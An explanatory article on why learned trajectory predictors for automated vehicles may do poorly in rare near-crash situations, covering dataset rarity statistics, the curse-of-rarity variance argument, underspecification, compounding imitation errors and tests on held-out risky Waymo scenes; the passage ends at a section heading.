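# Why learned models of road users are weak in rare, dangerous interactions, and what theory-based models can add

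## Models of road users, the data they learn from, and how rare danger is in those data

A road user behaviour model is a computer model that predicts what a driver, cyclist or pedestrian will do next in a given traffic situation. Traffic engineers originally used such models mainly to study traffic flow. Developers of automated vehicles now rely on them too, as do the regulators who decide whether those vehicles may use public roads.

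Most newer models of road users are learned models, usually neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. Older, mechanistic models are based on a theory of how people perceive, decide and move. Almost all the recorded traffic is uneventful, and researchers disagree on how well a model trained on it reproduces road users' behaviour in the second or two before a collision. They also disagree on whether theory can compensate for the lack of dangerous examples.

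### What the models are for

An automated vehicle has to choose a path before the people around it have acted. Its prediction software estimates what they will do over the next few seconds, and its planning software, or planner, uses those estimates to choose the vehicle's path. A poor forecast does little harm on a quiet road, but in a conflict it can delay braking until it is too late to prevent a collision. For example, the planner may not brake in time if the prediction software wrongly forecasts that an oncoming driver will drift back into their own lane.

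Driver models can fail badly even in everyday driving. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted a published model to each of 3,279 human lane changes in moderately heavy highway traffic, then tested it in the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest. The study covered one model and one manoeuvre, so the percentage does not apply to other models.

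Developers also need simulated road users, because road testing alone takes too long. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation from German fatal-accident statistics that a vehicle would have to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres to prove that it is about twice as good as human drivers. The simplest simulated road user replays a recorded track regardless of what happens around it, so if the automated vehicle brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the car behind may drive straight through it. A traffic agent, which is a behaviour model that controls a road user in the simulation, can respond instead. But if agents don't behave like people, the simulation can give a false safety figure, because agents that brake more promptly than people avoid collisions that would have happened on a road,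 and clumsier agents have collisions that people would have avoided.

Regulators use behaviour models as a benchmark for automated vehicles. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, a vehicle should do at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, and the regulation includes two models of such a driver. One of them, the Japanese driver model, takes its parameters from emergency-braking experiments with trained drivers. Engineers run a driver model through simulated cut-ins, cut-outs and sudden braking, note which cases end in a collision, and then run the automated vehicle through the same cases. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's vehicle-rules forum later adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026. UN News (2026)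 reports that these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that the required evidence includes simulation.

If a benchmark driver notices danger too late, unsafe vehicles pass the test. Wang and colleagues point out that a benchmark driver who is too careful pushes developers towards vehicles too cautious to make progress in traffic.

### From a recording to a forecast

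A trajectory predictor is a learned model that turns recent movement into possible future paths. *MotionLM* (2023) is a typical example, built on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recordings from the driverless-car company Waymo. Its input is one second of data on the position, speed, acceleration and size of the road users around the recording vehicle, together with a map of the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. For each road user of interest, it outputs six possible paths over the next eight seconds, each with a likelihood. For a car nearing a junction, such a model might assign a likelihood of 0.6 to going straight on and 0.3 to turning right, and divide the remaining 0.1 among less likely paths.

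Training needs no human to label the answers, because each recording already contains what the road user went on to do. The network makes its forecast, a formula scores how far the forecast lies from the recorded future, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights to bring the average score down:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

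Here $x_i$ is the input from example $i$, $y_i$ is the future that followed, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the penalty, whose exact form differs between systems. The basic method weights every example equally, and the Waymo recordings yield about 1.1 million examples. A near-crash therefore counts as much in the average as a car driving down an empty street. The claim that rarity hinders learning starts from this equal weighting.

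A mechanistic model instead represents how a driver perceives danger and decides to brake. For example, a driver closing at 10 m/s on a car 20 m ahead cannot read off distance or speed, but the car's image grows on the driver's eye, and the rate of that growth is called looming. For a car of width $W$ at distance $d$, with closing speed $v$, the image spans an angle of roughly $W/d$ and grows at roughly $Wv/d^2$. A car 1.8 m wide looms at 0.045 radians per second from 20 m away. From 80 m, at the same closing speed, it looms at a sixteenth of that rate, and the driver may not notice that the gap is shrinking. In the model, looming above a perceptual threshold adds up over time as evidence for braking, and the driver brakes once the total reaches a set level. Psychologists call this account of decisions evidence accumulation.

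A few parameters determine how a mechanistic model behaves, and none of them comes from averaging over ordinary traffic. However, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) note in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* that existing mechanistic models tend to cover only one type of conflict, or one aspect of the response, such as its timing. Learned models, by contrast, generate whole paths across a wide range of traffic scenes.

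### Conflicts, near-crashes and crashes

Safety researchers rank dangerous encounters by severity, often in a pyramid because the more severe ones are rarer. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) uses a 1977 definition of a conflict as an encounter in which two road users would risk colliding "if their movements remain unchanged". Most conflicts end without a collision because someone slows down in time.

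A near-crash is a conflict in which somebody has to brake, steer or accelerate rapidly to prevent contact. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, add that the manoeuvre must not be premeditated. A driver who deliberately squeezes into a small gap has had a near-crash only if something unexpected follows, such as an unseen car in the next lane. They define a crash broadly, as any contact that measurably transfers energy or any unintended departure from the road, and grade crashes in four levels of severity, from airbag deployments and injuries down to a tyre clipping the kerb in a tight turn.

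The commonest measure of how close an encounter has come is time-to-collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed. For the driver in the example above:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{20\ \text{m}}{10\ \text{m/s}} = 2\ \text{s}$$

The visual angle divided by the looming rate gives the same two seconds (0.09 / 0.045), so an observer can estimate TTC without knowing distance or speed.

TTC assumes that relative speed and course stay constant, and it applies only when two objects are approaching each other (de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues, 2023, *PRISMA*). A driver who tailgates at 5 m, at exactly the speed of the car in front, therefore has no finite TTC. No single danger threshold suits every road, either. Jiao and colleagues observe that a TTC of three seconds could be dangerous at highway speed but unremarkable for a driver slowing towards an urban intersection. Many encounters with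 a TTC below 1.5 seconds still end safely (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *Simulating the Unseen*).

### How researchers score a model

Scores for trajectory predictors are mostly distances. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, averaged over the forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment. A forecast that is off by 1, 2 and 6 m at three successive moments has an ADE of 3 m and an FDE of 6 m. Because predictors output several paths, benchmarks commonly count only the best one. For a single road user, with $K$ predicted paths $s^k$ and an actual path $\hat{s}$ over $T$ moments, the score is:

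$$\text{minADE} = \frac{1}{T}\,\min_{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t - s^k_t\rVert$$

With minADE and minFDE, five of six forecasts can be far off without worsening the score, as long as the sixth is close. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the Waymo dataset, reports both measures alongside others, including the overlap rate, which counts how often the most likely forecast has road users colliding.

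These tests are open-loop, meaning that the forecast has no effect on the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what happens next. If it brakes slightly late, for example, it then has to respond to a smaller gap.

A further problem is distribution shift, in which the situations a model meets in use differ from those in its training data. Geography alone can cause it. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) report in *Argoverse 2* that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in wintertime Detroit, and warn that learned pedestrian behaviour might not transfer between cities either. A conflict on a familiar street can also be a distribution shift if its gaps, closing speeds and braking lie outside the range of the training data, so that the model has to extrapolate.

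### How often danger occurs, and how much of it the datasets hold

Police in the United States record about 6.7 million crashes a year over about 3.2 trillion vehicle miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the rate at about 2.1 crashes per million miles, or one every half a million miles or so. Deaths are more than 100 times rarer. Li and colleagues give a rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles for 2023.

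Police records miss most minor contacts. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports an estimate that human ride-hail drivers have one crash of any kind per 15,414 miles. For impacts at 5 mph or more, which the estimate treats as carrying a meaningful risk of injury, the rate is one per 85,027 miles.

Near-crashes are seldom officially recorded, so researchers have had to film them. The 100-Car study fitted cameras and sensors to 100 cars for about a year and gave the drivers no special instructions. *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) reports 82 crashes in roughly 2 million miles and almost 43,000 hours of driving, only 15 of which were reported to the police. Virginia Tech's *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005) also lists 761 near-crashes and 8,295 milder incidents.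 That is about one crash per 24,000 miles and one near-crash per 2,600 miles, or per 57 hours of driving.

The second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) repeated the exercise between 2010 and 2013 with about 3,400 drivers at six American sites. The Transportation Research Board, which administered the programme, gives the total in *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* as about 35 million vehicle miles and more than a million hours of video. Hankey and colleagues identified 1,549 crashes, of which only 271 were probably serious enough to report to the police and 637 were low-risk tyre strikes. They also found 2,705 near-crashes, or one per 13,000 miles, which is a fifth of the 100-Car rate.

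Much of that difference probably comes from the search. Algorithms flagged suspicious moments, such as braking harder than 0.65 g, and staff viewed portions of about 6.7% of the trips rather than the full million hours of video. Hankey and colleagues expected many near-crashes to remain undetected. For example, another car almost hitting the participant's car from the side might not trigger any of the algorithms. A later count supports this: *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods* (Dingus, Antin and colleagues, 2019) reports more than 6,900 near-crashes in over 32 million miles, or about one per 4,600 miles. Any published near-crash rate is therefore best read as a minimum.

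Researchers train and test trajectory predictors on datasets that cover far fewer hours. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a widely used one, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. The table compares three such datasets with the two filming studies. In the first three rows, the last column gives a rough estimate based on applying the 100-Car rate to the hours recorded.

| Recordings | Amount | Hours | Near-crashes | Source |
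|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes of 20 s | 5.5 | 0.1 expected | Caesar and colleagues |
| Waymo Open Motion | about 104,000 segments of 20 s | 574 | 10 expected | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Argoverse 2 (forecasting) | 250,000 scenarios of 11 s | 763 | 14 expected | Wilson and colleagues |
| 100-Car | about 2 million miles | almost 43,000 | 761 counted | Virginia Tech |
| SHRP2 | about 35 million miles | over 1 million | 2,705 counted at first | Hankey and colleagues |

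The estimates for the training datasets are crude and may well be too low. Both large datasets keep only selected scenes because, as Wilson and colleagues put it, "Much of driving is boring". Waymo's engineers searched orders of magnitude more driving than they kept, looking for merges, unprotected turns, close passes and high accelerations. Each scene also includes dozens of road users besides the recording vehicle. The Waymo dataset holds 7.64 million tracks averaging about seven seconds, or some 15,000 hours in total. At the 100-Car rate, that would mean around 260 near-crashes, although those hours include pedestrians and probably many parked cars. Even several times that number would be a tiny fraction of the 1.1 million examples.

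Developers cannot simply train on the filming studies instead, because a trajectory predictor needs the movements of everyone nearby. The SHRP2 cars carried four cameras, accelerometers and a forward radar, which recorded the participating driver closely but the surrounding traffic only in part. Li and colleagues add that many SHRP2 events lack synchronised data from all the sensors, and that police crash databases have millions of records but hold only basic facts such as place and time.

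## The statistical argument: why rare events teach a model little

Researchers have given four reasons to doubt that a model can learn enough from a few hundred near-crashes among 1.1 million training examples, or infer from ordinary driving what people do in danger. Rare examples may have little effect on training because routine ones far outnumber them. Many different models may fit routine driving equally well but predict different behavior in a conflict. Small errors may build up once a model controls a simulated car. Finally, people in an emergency may react through processes that ordinary driving hardly uses. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs.

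### How rare examples get lost in training

A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the penalty on a training example. Training averages these gradients over a batch of examples and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the penalty. Because a batch is only a sample of traffic, its average gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient for traffic as a whole.

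Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study automated vehicles, gave the name "curse of rarity" to what happens when only a tiny share of the examples is informative. They set out the idea in a preprint, Liu and Feng (2022), *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, and revised it for the journal *Nature Communications* as Liu and Feng (2024), *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They divide all events into normal ones, $A$, and critical but rare ones, $B$, which make up a share $\rho$ of the data. They then compare two estimates of the gradient:

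$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \qquad\qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\mathbb{1}_B(x_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$ for one weight of the network, and $\mathbb{1}_B(x_i)$ is 1 if the example belongs to $B$ and 0 otherwise. The left-hand estimate is the ordinary one, and the right-hand estimate replaces the gradient of every routine example with zero.

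The theorem needs two assumptions. One is that the gradients from routine examples cancel out, so that $\mathbb{E}[g\,\mathbb{1}_A] = 0$. The other is that dangerous examples have gradients of the same typical size as the rest, so that $\mathbb{E}[g^2\,\mathbb{1}_B] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. Under the first assumption both estimates have the same average, $\mu$. A single term of the ordinary estimate has variance $\mathbb{E}[g^2]-\mu^2$. A single term of the $B$-only estimate has variance $\rho\,\mathbb{E}[g^2]-\mu^2$, which is at most $\rho$ times as large. Therefore:

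$$\text{Var}(\tilde{\mu}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\text{Var}(\hat{\mu})$$

Liu and Feng suggest $\rho = 10^{-6}$ as an example. The ordinary estimate then has at least a million times the variance of the $B$-only estimate. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the ordinary method needs at least a million times as many examples to be equally precise.

Despite that factor, if gradients keep their usual size as danger becomes rarer, the noise in ordinary training stays about the same while the signal shrinks. The 2022 preprint also makes this point. In the 2024 version, Liu and Feng write that the variance of the ordinary estimate grows exponentially with rarity (measured as $-\log_{10}\rho$, so in proportion to $1/\rho$), provided that the $B$-only variance does not shrink at the same rate. But under their own second assumption, the $B$-only variance does shrink with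 $\rho$, unless gradients in general become larger as danger becomes rarer.

As a simple case, suppose that every gradient has size 1, the routine ones cancel, and the dangerous ones all point the same way. With $\rho = 10^{-6}$, the true average gradient is 0.000001. The noise in a batch of 1,000 examples is about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03, which is some 30,000 times the true average. On average, 999 in 1,000 such batches contain no dangerous example. The noise falls to the size of the true average only at $10^{12}$ examples. The $B$-only estimate reaches that level with a million examples, which would contain one dangerous event on average.

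For trajectory predictors, one in a million may be too pessimistic. Dividing the rough estimate of 260 near-crashes in the Waymo data by 1.1 million examples gives a $\rho$ of about 0.00024 and a factor of about 4,200. $\rho$ also depends on what $B$ includes. Liu and Feng argue that $B$ must include near-misses as well as crashes, because a model that learns to avoid crashes needs examples of both success and failure. They would also exclude the uneventful early part of a recording that ends in a crash.

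### When the theorem's assumptions hold

The theorem fits Liu and Feng's earlier problem of training simulated vehicles to make an automated one crash. Routine driving contains almost no information about how to cause a crash, so its gradients contribute little to the training.

For a network that learns to predict traffic, however, the two assumptions tend to hold at opposite ends of training. Early on, the network learns nearly everything from ordinary scenes, such as that cars keep to their lanes, slow for bends and stop at red lights. The gradients from those scenes do not cancel until the network fits routine driving about as well as it can. The equal-size assumption is most plausible at the start, when the weights are still random, as Liu and Feng note. Later, the network makes small errors on routine scenes and probably larger ones on dangerous scenes, so the dangerous scenes produce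 larger gradients. If their squared gradients were 100 times the overall average, the factor of a million would drop to about 10,000.

Liu and Feng treat both assumptions as mathematical conveniences. They say the problem persists as long as the routine contribution is near zero and much smaller than the contribution from $B$. But that condition is hard to meet, because the contribution from $B$ is itself tiny. In the example above it is one millionth, so the routine gradients would have to cancel to well below that.

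The assumption about routine data also fails when routine and dangerous driving share structure. Suppose that people always brake in proportion to 1/TTC, whether the situation is calm or desperate. A model with that rule built in has only the constant of proportionality to learn, and every gentle stop at a traffic light helps to estimate it. Routine examples then help the model learn how people brake in danger, and discarding them would be a mistake. Liu and Feng allow for this under the heading of reasoning from $A$, and point out that people usually learn to drive in less than 100 hours. At the rate found in the 100-Car study, a learner would have about two near-crashes in that time. Learners have years of experience with moving objects that a network lacks, but their example shows that rarity alone doesn't make learning impossible.

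A weaker version of the claim follows from the equal weighting of training examples, without any theorem. Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, warned that a system trained this way might be "oblivious of high errors caused by rare events". Suppose a predictor is off by 1 m on routine scenes and by 10 m on the 0.024% that are dangerous. Its average error is 1.002 m. A second predictor that was off by 1 m on both kinds of scene would have an average error only 2 mm lower, and other differences between the two models could easily mask that improvement.

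### Models that agree on routine data and differ in danger

Routine data may also fail to determine a single answer, even for an optimiser with no noise. For example, suppose two invented models predict how hard a driver brakes when closing on a car ahead. Model A predicts braking of $8 \times (1/\text{TTC})$ m/s², where TTC is the time to collision in seconds. Model B predicts the same but never more than 1.6 m/s². The two agree whenever TTC is at least five seconds. If the training data contain only such situations, both models have the same error on every example, so neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimiser can separate them.

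Now put both models in the earlier example, 20 m behind a car and closing at 10 m/s, where 1/TTC is 0.5 per second. Model A brakes at 4 m/s². If it holds that level, the distance it needs to remove the closing speed is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 12.5\ \text{m}$$

and it avoids contact with 7.5 m to spare. Model B brakes at 1.6 m/s² and would need 31.25 m. After 20 m its closing speed is still

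$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 1.6 \times 20} = 6\ \text{m/s}$$

so it hits the car ahead at about 22 km/h. Letting model B adjust its braking on the way would not help, because it is already at its ceiling.

Real training procedures show the same ambiguity. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data, which is data from the same source that the developers set aside for testing. In one case, they built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. All 1,000 did about equally well on held-out British participants. On participants from other backgrounds, the scores varied far more, and a model's score in one group was only weakly related to its score in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135).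 They found the same kind of ambiguity in image recognition, language processing and the prediction of clinical risk, but they did not test driving models.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar case in which the training data contain a misleading pattern. A misleading pattern should give every copy of a model the same defect. With underspecification, copies that differ only in the random numbers used to start training can behave differently in new situations. Developers can therefore look for underspecification by training several copies and comparing them on unusual scenes. Agreement would not prove the copies right, since they might all share model B's ceiling.

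Whether a trained network would resemble model A or model B depends on how it extrapolates, and there is research supporting both possibilities. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied simple networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Outside the training range, the networks' outputs quickly settled into straight lines. They proved this for a two-layer network of unlimited width and found the same pattern in experiments with other depths and widths. A network of this kind with 1/TTC as its input would behave like model A, because model A's rule is a straight line in 1/TTC.

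Extrapolation depends heavily on the choice of inputs. MotionLM and similar predictors receive positions and speeds, but 1/TTC is speed divided by distance, so it does not change linearly with distance. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the training data in the example include no gaps shorter than 50 m. Model A's braking at 50 m is 1.6 m/s² and rises by 0.032 m/s² for each metre that the gap shrinks. Extending that slope in a straight line to 20 m gives 2.56 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². At 2.56 m/s², the car would stop closing after 19.5 m, with half a metre left. Xu and colleagues conclude that networks extrapolate well when their designers build the right non-linear relationships into the architecture or the inputs, and that this takes domain knowledge or a long search. A theory of which quantities drivers respond to would provide such knowledge.

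Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found behaviour closer to model B's when they tested larger networks on eight image and text datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant, often close to the best single guess one could make without seeing the input. For a braking model trained on squared error, that guess is the average braking in the data. Most recorded driving involves very little braking or steering. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025), which ranks driving examples by how unusual the driver's action was, classes emergency braking and sharp evasive turns as rare and driving straight on as overwhelmingly common. A network that drifted towards the average would therefore brake even less than model B.

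The drift can also be useful. On unfamiliar inputs, a network that outputs a range as well as a best estimate tends towards a wide range, which a planner could treat as a warning. But Kang and colleagues found exceptions, and it is unclear how far their result applies to traffic. A near-crash may differ little from ordinary scenes, because it has the same cars, lanes and signals, and perhaps only one gap and one closing speed are unusual.

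Mechanistic models can be underdetermined too. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard epidemic model, which has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ days and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ days both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the first epidemic eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 51%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to data simulated from that same model, so the theory was exactly right, but the forecasts of the peak still differed by orders of magnitude.

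Epidemiologists get around this problem by measuring the infectious period in patients. Similarly, researchers building a driver model could run an experiment to measure the smallest amount of looming people can detect, instead of fitting that threshold to ordinary traffic data. A theory limits the form the model can take, but some of its parameters may still have to come from outside the routine data.

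### How small errors build up

A model that copies recorded behaviour trains only on situations that the recorded people got into. Once it controls a simulated car, its own small errors lead it into situations missing from its training data, where it may do worse, and the new errors take it even further from that data.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose that a model makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations like those in the recordings, and that it runs for $T$ steps. It has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong as well, so the expected number of mistakes is at most about

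$$T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$$

For a simulated driver that makes ten decisions a second for eight seconds, $T$ is 80. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the expected number of mistakes is 0.08 if errors do not spread and at most 6.4 if they do. Over 16 seconds, the two figures are 0.16 and 25.6.

This is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that errors do grow with the square of the horizon in some problems, but grow more slowly in many others. For example, a driver who drifts 10 cm within a lane can steer back. They also proposed a correction called DAgger, in which the learned model acts, an expert shows what to do in each situation it reaches, and the model is retrained with those answers added to its training data. After enough rounds the bound becomes roughly $uT\varepsilon$,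 where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the model itself creates, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total error if the expert takes over afterwards.

If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. But Ross and colleagues note that $u$ can be as large as $T$ in the worst case, and then the correction doesn't improve the bound. Some conflicts fit this worst case. A driver closing at 10 m/s who can brake at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 m, so once the gap is shorter, no expert can prevent contact by braking. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the situations where a late reaction matters most.

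Finding the expert is also a practical obstacle. Ross and colleagues trained models to play two video games, with a human player as the expert in one and a planning program in the other, so they could ask for as many answers as they needed. A behaviour model has to reproduce what ordinary road users would do, and researchers can't ask the drivers in a recording how they would have reacted if the gap had been 5 m shorter. Researchers would need to put people into those situations in a driving simulator.

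Another correction is to disturb the expert's driving. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, injected noise into the driving for 10% of their training data, so that the data showed the expert recovering. Their expert was a program with perfect knowledge of a simulated town, but doing the same to human drivers on public roads would be dangerous.

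The problem is also smaller for prediction than for simulation. Prediction software in an automated vehicle restarts from newly measured positions several times a second, so one bad forecast does not affect the next. A simulated traffic agent is not reset in this way, so what it does after braking late depends on whether it extrapolates like model A or model B.

In tests on models that steer a simulated car, prediction error was a weak guide to how well a model drove. Codevilla and colleagues found that two models with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in driving quality. They suggest this is because errors that fall randomly to the left and right make the car wobble slightly, while errors of the same size that always fall on one side take it off the road. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with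 82 model variants on longer and busier routes. Two error measures that had done well in the earlier study now correlated with overall driving quality at only 0.22 and 0.56. The correlation reached 0.69 when they gave more weight to errors on examples where the model's own outputs were unstable, which gives some support to the idea that driving problems come from situations the data cover poorly.

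These experiments cannot show how much of the gap comes from compounding. Aich and colleagues also attribute the gap to averages over mostly uneventful data and to distance scores that treat a harmless error and a fatal one alike if they are the same size. Their models learned from a rule-based program, so the results don't show how closely a model imitates people.

### Whether people behave differently in emergencies

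The remaining argument concerns people rather than models. If drivers in an emergency rely on processes they don't use in ordinary traffic, routine recordings contain no evidence of those processes. Similarly, a tyre's grip rises steadily with the steering angle in gentle cornering, and measurements from gentle corners, however many, don't show where it starts to slide.

In its strict form, this claim is the strongest of the four. A parameter that affects behaviour only in emergencies has a gradient of exactly zero on every routine example. Liu and Feng's first assumption then holds for that parameter throughout training, and no amount of additional routine driving data would change its estimate.

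In the lecture *Modelling human interaction to improve traffic safety and vehicle automation* (2021), Markkula, a behaviour modeller at the University of Leeds, contrasts routine driving with near-crashes. In routine driving, people react after short delays, correct themselves continually and apply about the right amount of control. In near-crashes, they react after long and variable delays, make little correction during a manoeuvre, and apply too much or too little control.

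However, Markkula's own framework attributes routine and emergency behaviour to the same mechanisms. These include evidence accumulation, control through discrete adjustments, and rules of thumb for how hard to brake or steer, which people have tuned to ordinary driving. On this account, drivers overreact because a rule that works in routine traffic works poorly outside it.

That weakens the claim considerably, because if the mechanisms are shared, routine data carry some information about emergencies, and a model with the right structure could use it. A flexible network without that structure could still fit the short delays and smooth corrections of routine driving without representing what produces them. The case for theory depends on emergencies being partly like routine driving. If they were entirely separate, a mechanistic model fitted to routine driving would have no advantage either.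 If they were simply more of the same, a network might extrapolate well enough without theory. Which of these three possibilities is closest to the truth depends on how people respond in near-crashes.

### Where the argument came from

In his lecture, Markkula made an early case for combining the two kinds of model. He credited learned models with realistic-looking routine traffic, but noted that behaviour in crashes and near-crashes is "very rare in any real-traffic dataset". He was also concerned that it is hard to know whether a learned model captures the subtleties of how people negotiate with each other on the road. He proposed adding conceptual models, which define and describe the behaviour that matters, and cognitive models, which represent the underlying mechanisms. These would complement learned models rather than replace them, because cognitive models work in constrained scenarios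 and learned ones can handle unconstrained traffic. He listed whether learned models generalise to near-crashes as an open question.

Liu and Feng's preprint appeared a year later and expressed the concern about rarity mathematically. They suggest different remedies: training on the rare events themselves, building models that generalise and reason better, and making dangerous events less frequent, for instance with roadside sensors. Liu's team was already using the first of these to speed up the testing of automated vehicles (University of Michigan, 2023). The 2024 version of the preprint mentions combining deep learning with traditional models to prevent unsafe behaviour, but neither version proposes models of human perception and decision-making. The theorem supports the view, which Markkula shares, that rarity makes these events hard to learn, but it doesn't show whether cognitive theory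 would help.

This diagnosis has since become standard. *RCG* (2025) describes driving datasets as consisting overwhelmingly of normal driving, with critical interactions sparse or missing, and *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) still treats the curse of rarity as a major obstacle. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls rare events a major source of abrupt failure in learned driving systems. All three papers make this point to introduce a new method, so their agreement shows that researchers widely accept the argument but adds little evidence that it is correct.

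The theory is not enough to calculate how badly a real predictor does in a real conflict, because that depends on how much structure routine and dangerous driving share and on how the particular network extrapolates beyond its training data. In the braking example, changing only the extrapolation turns a stop with 7.5 m to spare into an impact at 6 m/s. Only tests on unusual scenes can show which of the two a trained network resembles.

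## Tests on held-out and altered scenes: how trajectory predictors fail

Researchers can test a predictor on unusual scenes without recording new ones, either by holding the unusual scenes in an existing dataset out of training or by altering ordinary ones. Both tests are open-loop, so they can't show what a bad forecast would lead to.

### Holding back the riskiest scenes

Developers usually split a dataset at random, which makes the test scenes resemble the training scenes. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, split about 45,000 Waymo scenes deliberately instead. Their method has two parts. A characterisation function $c$ describes each scene by one property, such as how risky it is, and a splitting function $f$ uses that property to decide which scenes the model may train on. For risk, the rule is a simple cut-off:

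$$f(c(s)) = \begin{cases}\text{test} & \text{if } c(s) \ge q_{0.85}\\ \text{training or validation} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c(s)$ is the risk score of scene $s$, and 85% of scenes score below $q_{0.85}$. The riskiest 15% form the test set. Most of the other scenes go into training, and the rest form a validation set, used to measure how well the model does on new low-risk scenes like those it trained on.

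The risk score comes from an earlier test by Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*. It combines features of a road user's own motion, such as speed and acceleration, with features of each encounter, such as 1/TTC and the braking needed to avoid contact. For road user $i$, it takes the highest value that each feature reaches during the scene and adds these up with fixed weights:

$$\text{score}_i = \mathbf{w}_{\text{own}} \cdot \max_t \mathbf{v}_i(t) \;+\; \sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{w}_{\text{pair}} \cdot \max_t \mathbf{v}_{ij}(t)$$

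A scene's score is a weighted sum of its road users' scores, adjusted for the number of road users. Stoler and colleagues also calculate the score that a road user would have received by continuing along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, and keep the higher of the two scores. A driver who brakes early for a queue can therefore score highly even though the recorded encounter looks calm. Navarro and colleagues adapted the score to the viewpoint of the one vehicle in each scene whose path the models predict.

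They trained four predictors with between 1.5 million and 27.2 million weights. All four are transformers, neural networks that learn which of their inputs matter to one another. They also trained a simple baseline that receives the vehicle's own past path but no map or information about other road users. Besides minFDE, they report a collision rate, the share of cases where a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of another road user's recorded path.

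With a random split, the average displacement error was less than 1% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. When the risky scenes were held out for testing, mean minFDE was 10.9% higher on the test scenes and the mean collision rate was 25.6% higher. Those means include the baseline; for the four transformers alone, the increases averaged 12.9% and 30.0%.

In the table, the "random" columns give test results for models trained on a random split, and the other columns give results for models trained without the risky scenes.

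| Model | minFDE, random | minFDE, low-risk | minFDE, risky | Collisions, random | Collisions, low-risk | Collisions, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.69 m | 10.96 m | 11.29 m | 4.6% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.50 m | 2.76 m | 3.35 m | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.33 m | 3.83 m | 4.14 m | 6.9% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Wayformer | 2.33 m | 2.11 m | 2.36 m | 6.1% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
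| MTR | 3.32 m | 3.19 m | 3.52 m | 5.6% | 5.5% | 7.0% |

### Why displacement error can hide collisions

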